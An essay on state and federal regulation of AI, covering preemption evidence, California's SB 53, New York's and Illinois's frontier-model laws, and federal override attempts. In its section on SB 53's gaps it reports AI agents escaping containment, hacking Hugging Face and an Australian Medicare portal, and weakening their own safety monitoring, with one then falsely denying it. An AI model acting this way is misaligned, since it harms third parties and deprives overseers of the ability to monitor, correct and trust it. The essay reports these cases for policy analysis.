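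Mason and colleagues also argue that these studies omit the benefits of preemption. They cite research on Iowa, which banned ATM surcharges until 2003 while neighboring Minnesota allowed them. The ban reduced ATM entry in Iowa counties along the Minnesota border by about 12%. They also cite Gary Whalen, an OCC economist who studied bank stock prices around the agency's preemption announcements. He concluded that state lending laws had most burdened smaller companies operating in several states. Varied state rules could plausibly impose a similar burden in any industry, including AI, but weighing compliance costs against extra defaults requires deciding what each is worth.

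Mason and colleagues quote a 2008 article by Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, two critics of the banks, who accepted that uniform federal rules for consumer credit might well be more efficient than varied state ones. Bar-Gill and Warren blamed "the failure of federal law to offer a suitable alternative". The mortgage studies are consistent with this view. They measure what happened when weak federal rules replaced strong state ones, so they are not evidence of what a strong federal rule would have done. Ding and colleagues recommend a federal floor with stricter state laws on top, but their data cannot show that this works better than a good federal ceiling, because nobody tried one.

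### Guns that cross state lines

State gun laws provide a test of whether people get around a strict rule by going to a neighboring state. When police recover a gun at a crime, federal agents can often trace it to the state where a dealer first sold it. Knight (2013), in *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities*, used 2009 federal data on these traces to map the flow of guns between states, as The Journalist's Resource explains. Guns tended to move from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, and more moved between states that were close together. Knight also found that criminal possession of guns tends to be more common in states near those with weak laws.

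*Firearm laws and illegal firearm flow between US states* (2020) reached the same conclusion with a different model that accounts for the structure of the whole network of states. Each additional 1,000 kilometers between two states reduced gun transfers by 65%, so a distance of 2,000 kilometers would reduce them by about 88%. Sharing a border multiplied transfers by about 2.5.

A strict law can reduce the number of crime guns even while these flows grow, so the flows don't prove that strict laws fail. In an invented example, police in a state recover 100 crime guns a year, 60 bought locally and 40 from elsewhere. A new law cuts the local guns to 20, and traffickers bring in 10 more from outside. The total falls to 70, while the share from outside rises from 40% to 71%. Outside guns replaced 10 of the 40 local guns that the law removed, so leakage is 25%. This is the equivalent of s, the share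 of banned face searches that someone else runs. Traces show where guns came from, but measuring leakage also requires an estimate of how many crime guns there would have been without the law.

Distance slows gun trafficking because someone has to drive the guns. Police can email a photograph 2,000 kilometers as easily as 20, yet the officers in Austin and San Francisco who got around their cities' facial recognition bans turned to nearby agencies. Officers' reliance on people they know may limit these workarounds, as distance limits trafficking. Neither distance nor personal acquaintance would do much to limit access to a frontier model that anyone can use over the internet.

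### Whether city rules lead to state rules

*Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden 2006) describes two opposite ways a city rule can affect its state legislature. The rule might show state legislators that the policy is workable and popular, so that they follow, which the paper calls a snowball effect. Or it might act as a pressure valve, satisfying the people who wanted the rule most, who then stop pressing the state. Before this study, scholars had not tested which of the two occurs.

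Shipan and Volden studied whether a state became more or less likely to adopt three types of antismoking law as its cities did, accounting for the influence of other states and the national government. City laws made a state law more likely, a snowball effect, only in states with strong health lobbies or professional legislatures (those with long sessions, good pay and staff). Where the legislature was less professional and health advocates were weak, city laws made a state law less likely.

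They argue that someone has to bring the cities' experience to state legislators. Legislators with staff can study what cities did, and a lobby that won in the cities can use its victories as evidence. But states with professional legislatures and strong lobbies also differ from others in many other ways, and since these qualities weren't assigned at random, those differences may explain the result.

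Discussion in Congress seems to have a similar effect. USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* summarizes later work in which McCann, Shipan and Volden found that national debate could push states to act. But it made reform less likely in states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies, perhaps because legislators hoped Congress would act instead. A long national debate over AI rules could therefore discourage some states from passing their own, even if Congress never passes any.

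The facial recognition bans offer too few cases to test this or to overturn the antismoking pattern, which is drawn from many states. Massachusetts required court orders after six of its municipalities had passed bans, and Maine, with a part-time legislature, passed a much stronger law after a ban in one city. If anything, the antismoking results would suggest the reverse.

### Data breaches and identity theft

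Data breach laws are closer to the 2025 state bills on frontier models, because they mostly require disclosure. A company that loses customers' personal information must tell them. The customers can then watch their accounts, and the company has a reason to improve its security. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) distinguishes two pressures on the company, damage to its reputation and the threat of lawsuits.

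States adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, so researchers could compare identity theft in states that had one with states that did not yet. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008) first found no statistically significant effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* The average reduction was 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. With more years of data, Romanosky and colleagues (2011) estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, so this would lower identity theft as a whole by at most about 2%.

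The outcome is hard to measure. The researchers used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and someone who receives a notice may be more likely to discover a theft and report it. That would make a law look less effective than it is. Companies also have customers in many states, so if a firm improves its security because one state requires disclosure, people in states without a law benefit too. This shrinks the difference between the states even though the law has worked.

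A later paper, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, calls the effectiveness of data breach notification laws "far from settled". Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, argues that treating these laws as one policy is a mistake. Some states require companies to notify regulators or credit monitoring agencies as well as customers, some let individuals sue, and states differ on how likely harm must be before a company has to disclose a breach. To find out which laws work and when, Kesari uses FTC reports since 2000 and compares each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states.

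Variation between states lets researchers answer this kind of question, which they could not do under a single national law. But even with six years of data, the first estimate showed no detectable effect, and it took two more years of data to show a small one. During the law's first few years, a legislature that wanted to copy the best version would have had to guess which one that was.

### Whom the states copy

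The argument that states serve as policy laboratories depends on other governments learning from their results. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) examined what predicted states' adoption of 602 policies over the past seven decades. From 1950 to 2000, the best predictors were prior adoption by nearby states and by states with similar voters. Since 2000, the strongest predictor has been prior adoption by states controlled by the same party. Policies also spread faster than they used to.

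A state that copies a neighbor may be learning from it, since nearby states may have similar problems and legislators can easily see what happened there. It may also be competing with the neighbor, or both may have needed the same law at the same time. The pair's own account in ProMarket mentions all of these explanations. Copying a political ally is harder to explain as learning, because a Republican state and a Democratic one with the same problem should both be interested in a policy that solved it.

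In the working paper that preceded the 2025 version, DellaVigna and Kim (2022) found that party control predicted adoption in the last two decades even after they accounted for voters' political preferences. This suggests that party control is not simply a proxy for what voters want. The newer pattern appears among both parties and across policy areas. These findings don't directly measure whether states copy policies that work, because the data would look the same if a state studied the evidence carefully before adopting an ally's law.

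Cities may have done somewhat better. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) followed antismoking policies in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with nearby cities, imitated larger ones and responded to pressure from state governments. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the other effects. Larger cities were better at learning, and smaller ones were more prone to imitate. Smoking rules in that period were also less tied to party than many state policies are now, so their history may give too favorable a picture of how AI rules will spread.

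DellaVigna and Kim also found that measures of a state's capacity did not predict whether it would be among the first to introduce a policy. This seems to conflict with the antismoking study, in which professional legislatures were important. One possible explanation is that any state can go first, and expertise matters more for judging what others have done.

Partisan copying also makes the effects of an AI law harder to measure. If states adopt the law because their allies did, they will probably adopt other laws from the same allies at about the same time. Researchers who compare adopters with non-adopters could then attribute the effects of all these laws to the AI law.

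### The data AI rules would need

The mortgage and gun studies succeeded because each had many events to count, and someone was already counting them for another purpose. About 250,000 (23%) of the 1.1 million loans that Ding and colleagues followed went into default. Mortgage investors needed monthly reports on every loan. Data disclosed under a separate federal law identified the lender, and each house was in only one state, so it was clear which rules applied.

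| Subject | Units compared | Outcome | Existing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage preemption | Over a million loans | Default, common | Monthly loan reports |
| Gun trafficking | Pairs of states | Recovered guns, common | Federal traces |
| Breach notification | States, year by year | Identity theft, common | Consumer complaints |
| Police face searches | About 22 cities with bans | Searches common, known wrongful arrests rare | A few public logs |
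| Frontier models | A handful of developers | Disasters, rare | Developers' disclosures |

Police facial recognition could support much better studies than it has. Virginia's ban, like the OCC's rule, created a comparison group within the state, because it bound local police but not the State Police. A researcher could compare the two before and after July 2021, and again after the replacement law. But the ban lasted only a year, the State Police handle different cases, and Virginia didn't require police to publish yearly search counts until the replacement law. Requiring those counts two years earlier would have given researchers a baseline from before the ban.

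Some other uses of AI are better suited to this research. Self-driving taxis operate on known streets under state rules, and they crash often enough for the crashes to be counted. Mortgage screening software makes decisions about individual applicants in known states, so economists could study those decisions much as Ding and colleagues studied loans. If Congress preempted state rules for only some companies in such a market, economists could repeat the 2004 comparison almost exactly. Preempting the rules for every company at once would leave only the comparison between states.

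Even comparing states mostly fails for frontier models, because a developer usually sells the same model in Texas as in California. If a California law makes that model safer, Texans get the safer model too, so the comparison shows no difference whether or not the law worked. The breach notification laws had the same kind of spillover, but to a lesser degree.

Researchers could instead compare developers, for example those just above and just below a law's training computation threshold. But a company near the threshold may change its training plans to stay below it. There are also only a few such companies, so the most informative evidence will probably be what each one published, reported or changed after a law took effect.

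## State frontier AI laws in operation

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American law aimed at catastrophes from frontier models, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 53 is the weaker successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as expensive ones.

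After the veto, Newsom convened experts to advise on frontier models, according to the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Under the approach they called "trust but verify", companies design their own safety practices but must disclose the evidence so that officials can check it. Wiener built SB 53 around that idea. One draft required yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the final text does not. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill became weaker after technology companies lobbied against it.

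### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the bill's duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes when it finds them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. These requirements concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction,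 a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

The law doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. A company could comply while promising very little in its framework. It can also weaken its framework at any time, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Since the state can fine a company for breaking its own promises, a cautious legal department has a reason to make fewer of them. Publicity gives companies a reason to promise more, because customers, employees and journalists can compare their frameworks.

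When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and of what outside evaluators did. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

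SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who happens to notice a problem, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) traces the narrow definition of a covered employee to late amendments.

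The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large, and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so they face no fine under SB 53 if they fail to report incidents as required.

### New York and Illinois follow

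New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out closer to SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version lowers the original's fines and drops its third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

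| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety framework | Required | Required of large developers | Required of large developers |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
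| Whistleblower protection | Yes | For safety staff | None |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, more for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office |

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring audits, a provision that California had dropped from an earlier draft and New York from its final text. The Illinois legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act with broad support in May 2026 (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law requires large AI companies to have risk mitigation frameworks and yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

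Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the Illinois law as part of a push for a national framework built by states. Because Democrats control the governments of California, New York and Illinois, this would fit the pattern of policy diffusion that DellaVigna and Kim found to be typical since 2000. The spread of these laws doesn't show that New York or Illinois learned from California's results, because New York's governor had settled on California's text before SB 53 took effect, and Illinois lawmakers had seen it in effect for only about five months.

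Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024 before any of these laws, addresses a different problem: discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It applies to businesses that use such software as well as those that make it. A developer could comply fully with the act and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons. Colorado postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 while legislators argued over how much of it to keep. The delay and dispute are better evidence about regulating thousands of ordinary businesses than about regulating a handful of frontier developers.

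### Do the state laws conflict?

So far, a frontier developer can comply with the California, New York and Illinois laws by following the strictest version of each duty, although a common argument for preemption is that companies cannot comply with fifty different AI laws. The developer can report every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are at risk, while also hiring an auditor to satisfy Illinois and protecting its safety staff to satisfy California. Meeting New York's deadline does not prevent it from meeting California's, whereas in the Supreme Court's example of an impossible conflict, no seller could legally sell the avocados.

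Lawyers disagree about how much the remaining differences matter. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* predicted that the amendment would leave the two states "largely converged". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment could make complying in several states somewhat easier. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, calls New York's law "another unique state standard", mostly because of the shorter deadline and the state's power to write further rules. Law firms sell compliance advice, which gives them some reason to emphasize differences and so lends weight to the reports of convergence.

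The combined rules are stricter than any one state's, because each state's strictest duty effectively applies nationwide. A developer is unlikely to have an auditor examine only what it does for customers in Illinois, so a legislature can raise costs for everyone by adding a single requirement. Three similar laws are manageable, but twenty laws requiring different audits would be harder to comply with and would strengthen the case for a federal ceiling.

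Publishing a framework probably costs the companies involved little. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already doing so voluntarily. If compliance with all three laws took ten employees at $300,000 a year each (invented figures), the total of $3 million a year would be 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Audits might cost more, depending on how thorough they are. MultiState reports that New York will also charge large developers assessments to pay for oversight.

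### The hack that California's law didn't cover

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one incident, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

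The text supports the state. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

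The law was written to address conduct such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model, but an agent that breaks into another company and only copies files doesn't qualify, even if the break-in is an alarming warning. The second item requires a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the first and third require someone to be hurt.

The same reasoning applies to an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Minor effects do not require a report under the first three items.

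Two other cases are harder to classify. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. That resembles the fourth item. But the agent may have lied only after weakening the monitoring, in which case the lie didn't help it do so, and OpenAI suggested the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence. The behavior would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which SB 53 leaves the developer to judge in the first instance. A developer that decides an incident isn't reportable doesn't have to explain why.

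Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It would have required a report when a model acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That would have covered near misses, though OpenAI could still have argued about whether the Hugging Face hack increased the risk of harm on that scale. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. A rule like that comes closer to what California officials would have needed in 2026.

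### What else the first year revealed

The public knows about OpenAI's incidents mainly because OpenAI published them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, along with whistleblower reports and summaries of risks from internal use. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymized totals each year, starting January 1, 2027. If developers filed reports in 2026, outsiders can't yet tell how many, or whether officials acted on them. San Francisco's police had to disclose much more about their facial recognition requests.

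The published frameworks have led to one public dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when such a model could also act autonomously over long periods, Fortune reported. The group could make its accusation only because OpenAI had put its commitments in writing, and SB 53 made breaking them potentially illegal. But the dispute was about how to interpret OpenAI's own wording, which the company could change.

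By autumn, state officials had concluded that the law was too weak. In September, Newsom signed two bills on outside oversight. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Newsom also signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites agents that worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security protocols. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026) covers an October hearing where legislators questioned AI executives.

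The resulting recommendations came out on November 18 in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards, instead of each company setting its own. Companies would have to get independent testing throughout training and release and report more kinds of incidents. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors without human input.

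These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. Still, the state passed a modest law, found that it missed several incidents, and proposed specific changes within a year. This is close to what Brandeis hoped states would do as laboratories, except that the state learned at least as much from OpenAI's disclosures as from the law's reporting system.

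### Claude and the 10^26 line

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving rewards for good answers. Legislators set it well above what most developers could afford, to spare small companies. But in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital also reported this in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

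The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to an Anthropic clarification quoted in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). So Anthropic counted roughly what the law counts, and most of these models are not frontier models under California's definition. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that Anthropic's strongest models may still have exceeded the threshold.

If Anthropic has trained at least one model above SB 53's threshold, it is a frontier developer and needs a framework, but the framework only has to cover its frontier models. Anthropic could legally release a model below the threshold without the transparency report. It would not have to report an incident that model caused, though SB 53 encourages developers to do so. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect safety staff who report dangers from general-purpose models of any size that their company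 builds. A company that had never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, however capable its models were.

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10^26 operations to produce today, and better methods cut this by a factor of three each year (both numbers are invented). It would take about 1.7 × 10^26 operations after one year, which is still above the threshold, but fall below it after two years, at about 0.6 × 10^26. The law would then stop covering the capability just as more companies became able to afford it.

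Developers can also use a large model's answers to train a smaller one. SB 53 counts the computation used to train and later modify the smaller model, but doesn't expressly count the computation that went into the larger one. Much of what made the larger model dangerous could therefore pass to a model the law doesn't cover.

Outsiders can't easily tell which models are covered, either. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude have typically been too high. Before December, a regulator or journalist who relied on those estimates would have assumed that SB 53 applied to models it didn't. Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that a rule based on size would miss dangerous smaller models, and this has turned out to be a fairly good criticism of SB 53, which he signed instead.

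Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. But a lower threshold would gradually cover many companies whose models are far from the frontier. New York and California already limit their heaviest duties to companies with over $500 million in revenue, and they could apply those duties to such a company's most capable models however it trained them. The drawback is that a small company with a much better training method would be exempt until its revenue passed that level.

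Another option is to measure the model itself. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that developers set common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A law based on pretraining loss alone could miss much of what makes an agent capable of a cyberattack.

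### Models the public never sees

A developer might use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or might never release it. SB 53 handles this better than a product law would, because it applies to developers that train a frontier model, whether or not they sell it. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months.

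The public learns much less about an unreleased model. A transparency report is due only when the developer makes a model available to outsiders, and showing it to an evaluator doesn't count. The quarterly summaries are confidential, and the developer may propose a different "reasonable schedule" for them. If a developer used an unreleased model to do most of its research, a few state employees might be the only outsiders with official information about the risk.

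Their ability to understand the summaries therefore matters. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. One member of the report's writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser now works at OpenAI. States and developers are evidently hiring from the same small group of experts, and developers can usually pay more.

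New York has a more promising arrangement on paper. Its new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to make its own rules and will receive money from assessments on developers. The department has long experience with large companies that are reluctant to share information, though its expertise is in banks and insurers.

### How quickly a state can fix a definition

California expected its law's definitions to become outdated, so the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change who and what the law covers. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, which they clearly cannot do under the current threshold of 10^26 operations.

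But the department can only recommend changes. The legislature has to pass a bill to adopt them, and ordinary California bills take effect the following January. If the department recommended a new threshold on January 1, 2027, and the legislature passed it that fall, it would take effect on January 1, 2028. An urgency bill could take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote.

New York can move faster when its leaders agree. Hochul signed the amendment that rewrote much of the RAISE Act 98 days after she approved the act. The new office can also add detail by regulation without waiting for the legislature, but a regulation that contradicted a definition in the act would invite a lawsuit. Illinois's governor signed that state's law less than two months after its final passage.

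Even with a two-year delay, the states would move faster than Congress, which has passed no comparable law. If Congress created a national agency with the power to change the threshold on its own, that agency could respond faster than any of the three states. The AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors mandated transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument works for the duty to publish a framework, which becomes obsolete more slowly than a numerical threshold, but deciding who has to publish one still depends on such a threshold.

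### What a state can reach

According to Newsom's executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California. That gives the state unusual leverage, because its courts can reach the companies' executives, employees and records. SB 53 might still apply to a company that moved its headquarters to Texas, since the law's definition of a developer doesn't mention location. New York's final act is more cautious and applies only to models developed or operated in the state, a limit that MultiState thinks may help the law survive legal challenges.

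The Constitution limits a state's power to regulate business elsewhere, though less than companies often suggest. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A rule for models sold to Californians has the same basic justification. California would have a weaker case for regulating a model that a Texas company trains and uses only in Texas, so the rules on internal use are probably the most vulnerable to a challenge if developers leave the state.

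A state's market gives it little leverage over a developer that doesn't need to sell there. A foreign company that lets anyone download its model for free has no California revenue to lose and may have no property in the state to seize. In the earlier example with five developers, that company could be the fifth, whose risk the state rule leaves unchanged.

Cities have even less power over frontier models. California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California's leaders don't want Congress to override state laws in the same way, though SB 53 does at least replace the local rules with a state one. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, can decide which AI tools its employees use, but it can't require either company to test a model.

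### Voting on data centers

A town may still have some control over the buildings where developers train and run models. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents of the data centers talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution. The voters were mostly not trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. The harms opponents raised fall mostly on people who live nearby, so Oates's case for local choice applies.

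The same votes do little to make frontier models safer. A developer can train a model in one state and sell it in a town that has banned data centers, whose residents will still face any risk it poses. The developer also needs only one willing town for each project. If each town independently had a 95% chance of refusing (an invented number), the chance that every town refused would be about 36% with 20 towns but only 0.6% with 100. The country has more than 3,000 counties. The limited availability of power lines and water narrows the choice of sites, but it is still wide.

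A month after the vote, it is too early to know how many of the rejected projects will move. The Cambridge moratorium on recombinant DNA sent some researchers to borrowed laboratories elsewhere, and data centers have less reason than biologists to stay near a particular university. Relocation could still delay developers and cost them money, and enough refusals could slow the growth of computing power nationwide. That would also slow hospitals, retailers and everyone else who rents the same machines. It would do less to restrain developers who can train frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

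## The federal attempts to override state AI laws

By early December 2026, no federal statute had overridden the states' AI laws, although the White House and members of Congress had proposed one several times. The first proposal would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years without replacing them. The most developed proposal would replace a few state duties with federal ones that are mostly stricter, and one of its sponsors now wants to let states go further.

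### Ten years without enforcement

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but no requirement that developers make their models safer. The moratorium would have barred any state "or political subdivision thereof" from enforcing a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI, provisions with criminal penalties, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology doing the same job.

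The Senate version made the moratorium a condition for receiving a share of $500 million in new broadband funding, so a state could have kept its AI laws by giving up the money. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The House text would have threatened local facial recognition bans. The bill used a federal definition of AI that covers machines that make predictions or recommendations, which includes face-matching software. Portland's ban on private use applies to this software but not to a shop assistant who recognizes a customer, so the exception for general laws would not have protected the ban. The city would have been unable to enforce it for ten years.

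Read literally, the moratorium also covered bans on police use, but a judge could have read it more narrowly, as the Supreme Court did with another federal law in 2004. That law stopped states from prohibiting "any entity" from offering telephone service. The Court still let Missouri bar its own cities from offering it, because Congress had not clearly expressed an intention to interfere between a state and its cities. The same reasoning could have left a council free to instruct its own police. The moratorium also did not require police to use the software, so a chief could still have refused to.

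Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Opponents objected to reviving "a sweeping moratorium" in the bill in a November 26 letter to congressional leaders, published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025). Congress passed the bill without a moratorium, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) counts as the second failure that year. Supporters had not settled on a public text, so nobody can determine how the moratorium would have affected facial recognition bans.

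### An order that cannot preempt

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), he had the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funding. The order included no new safety rules to replace the state rules it targeted.

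The order does not by itself void any state law. The Supremacy Clause puts the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, and an executive order is none of these. A president can tell federal lawyers which cases to bring but needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to cancel a state's law. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, wrote that the president lacks the authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order's drafters seem to have understood this, because they relied on lawsuits, grants and a request for legislation.

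The funding threat has a similar weakness, since Congress decides what conditions to attach to federal grants. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Trump could not withhold grants from San Francisco over its immigration policies without authorization from Congress. But even if a court would block the threat, a legislature that badly wants broadband money may drop an AI bill to avoid years of litigation.

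Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when state AI laws conflict with the federal prohibition on deceptive business practices. The theory is that a law against discriminatory software might force a developer to deceive customers by altering truthful answers. On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

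EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement has less force than the 2004 rule that exempted national banks from state mortgage laws, because the rule was a binding regulation. A judge could still find that a state law conflicts with the underlying federal statute, but only if the state law actually required deception. The theory is especially weak against California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish documents and report incidents but not to change their models' answers.

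Colorado replaced its AI Act, the task force's best-known target, before a judge could rule. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, and on May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people. According to EPIC, the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may have contributed, but Colorado's legislators were already reconsidering the act. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still treated a court ruling on the task force's or the FTC's theories as a future possibility.

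The order leaves local facial recognition bans in force. It also directed the president's advisers to draft legislation that would not override lawful state rules on several subjects, including state governments' own purchase and use of AI. If that exemption extends to cities, it would protect bans on police use but not Portland's ban on private use.

### What the pork case allows

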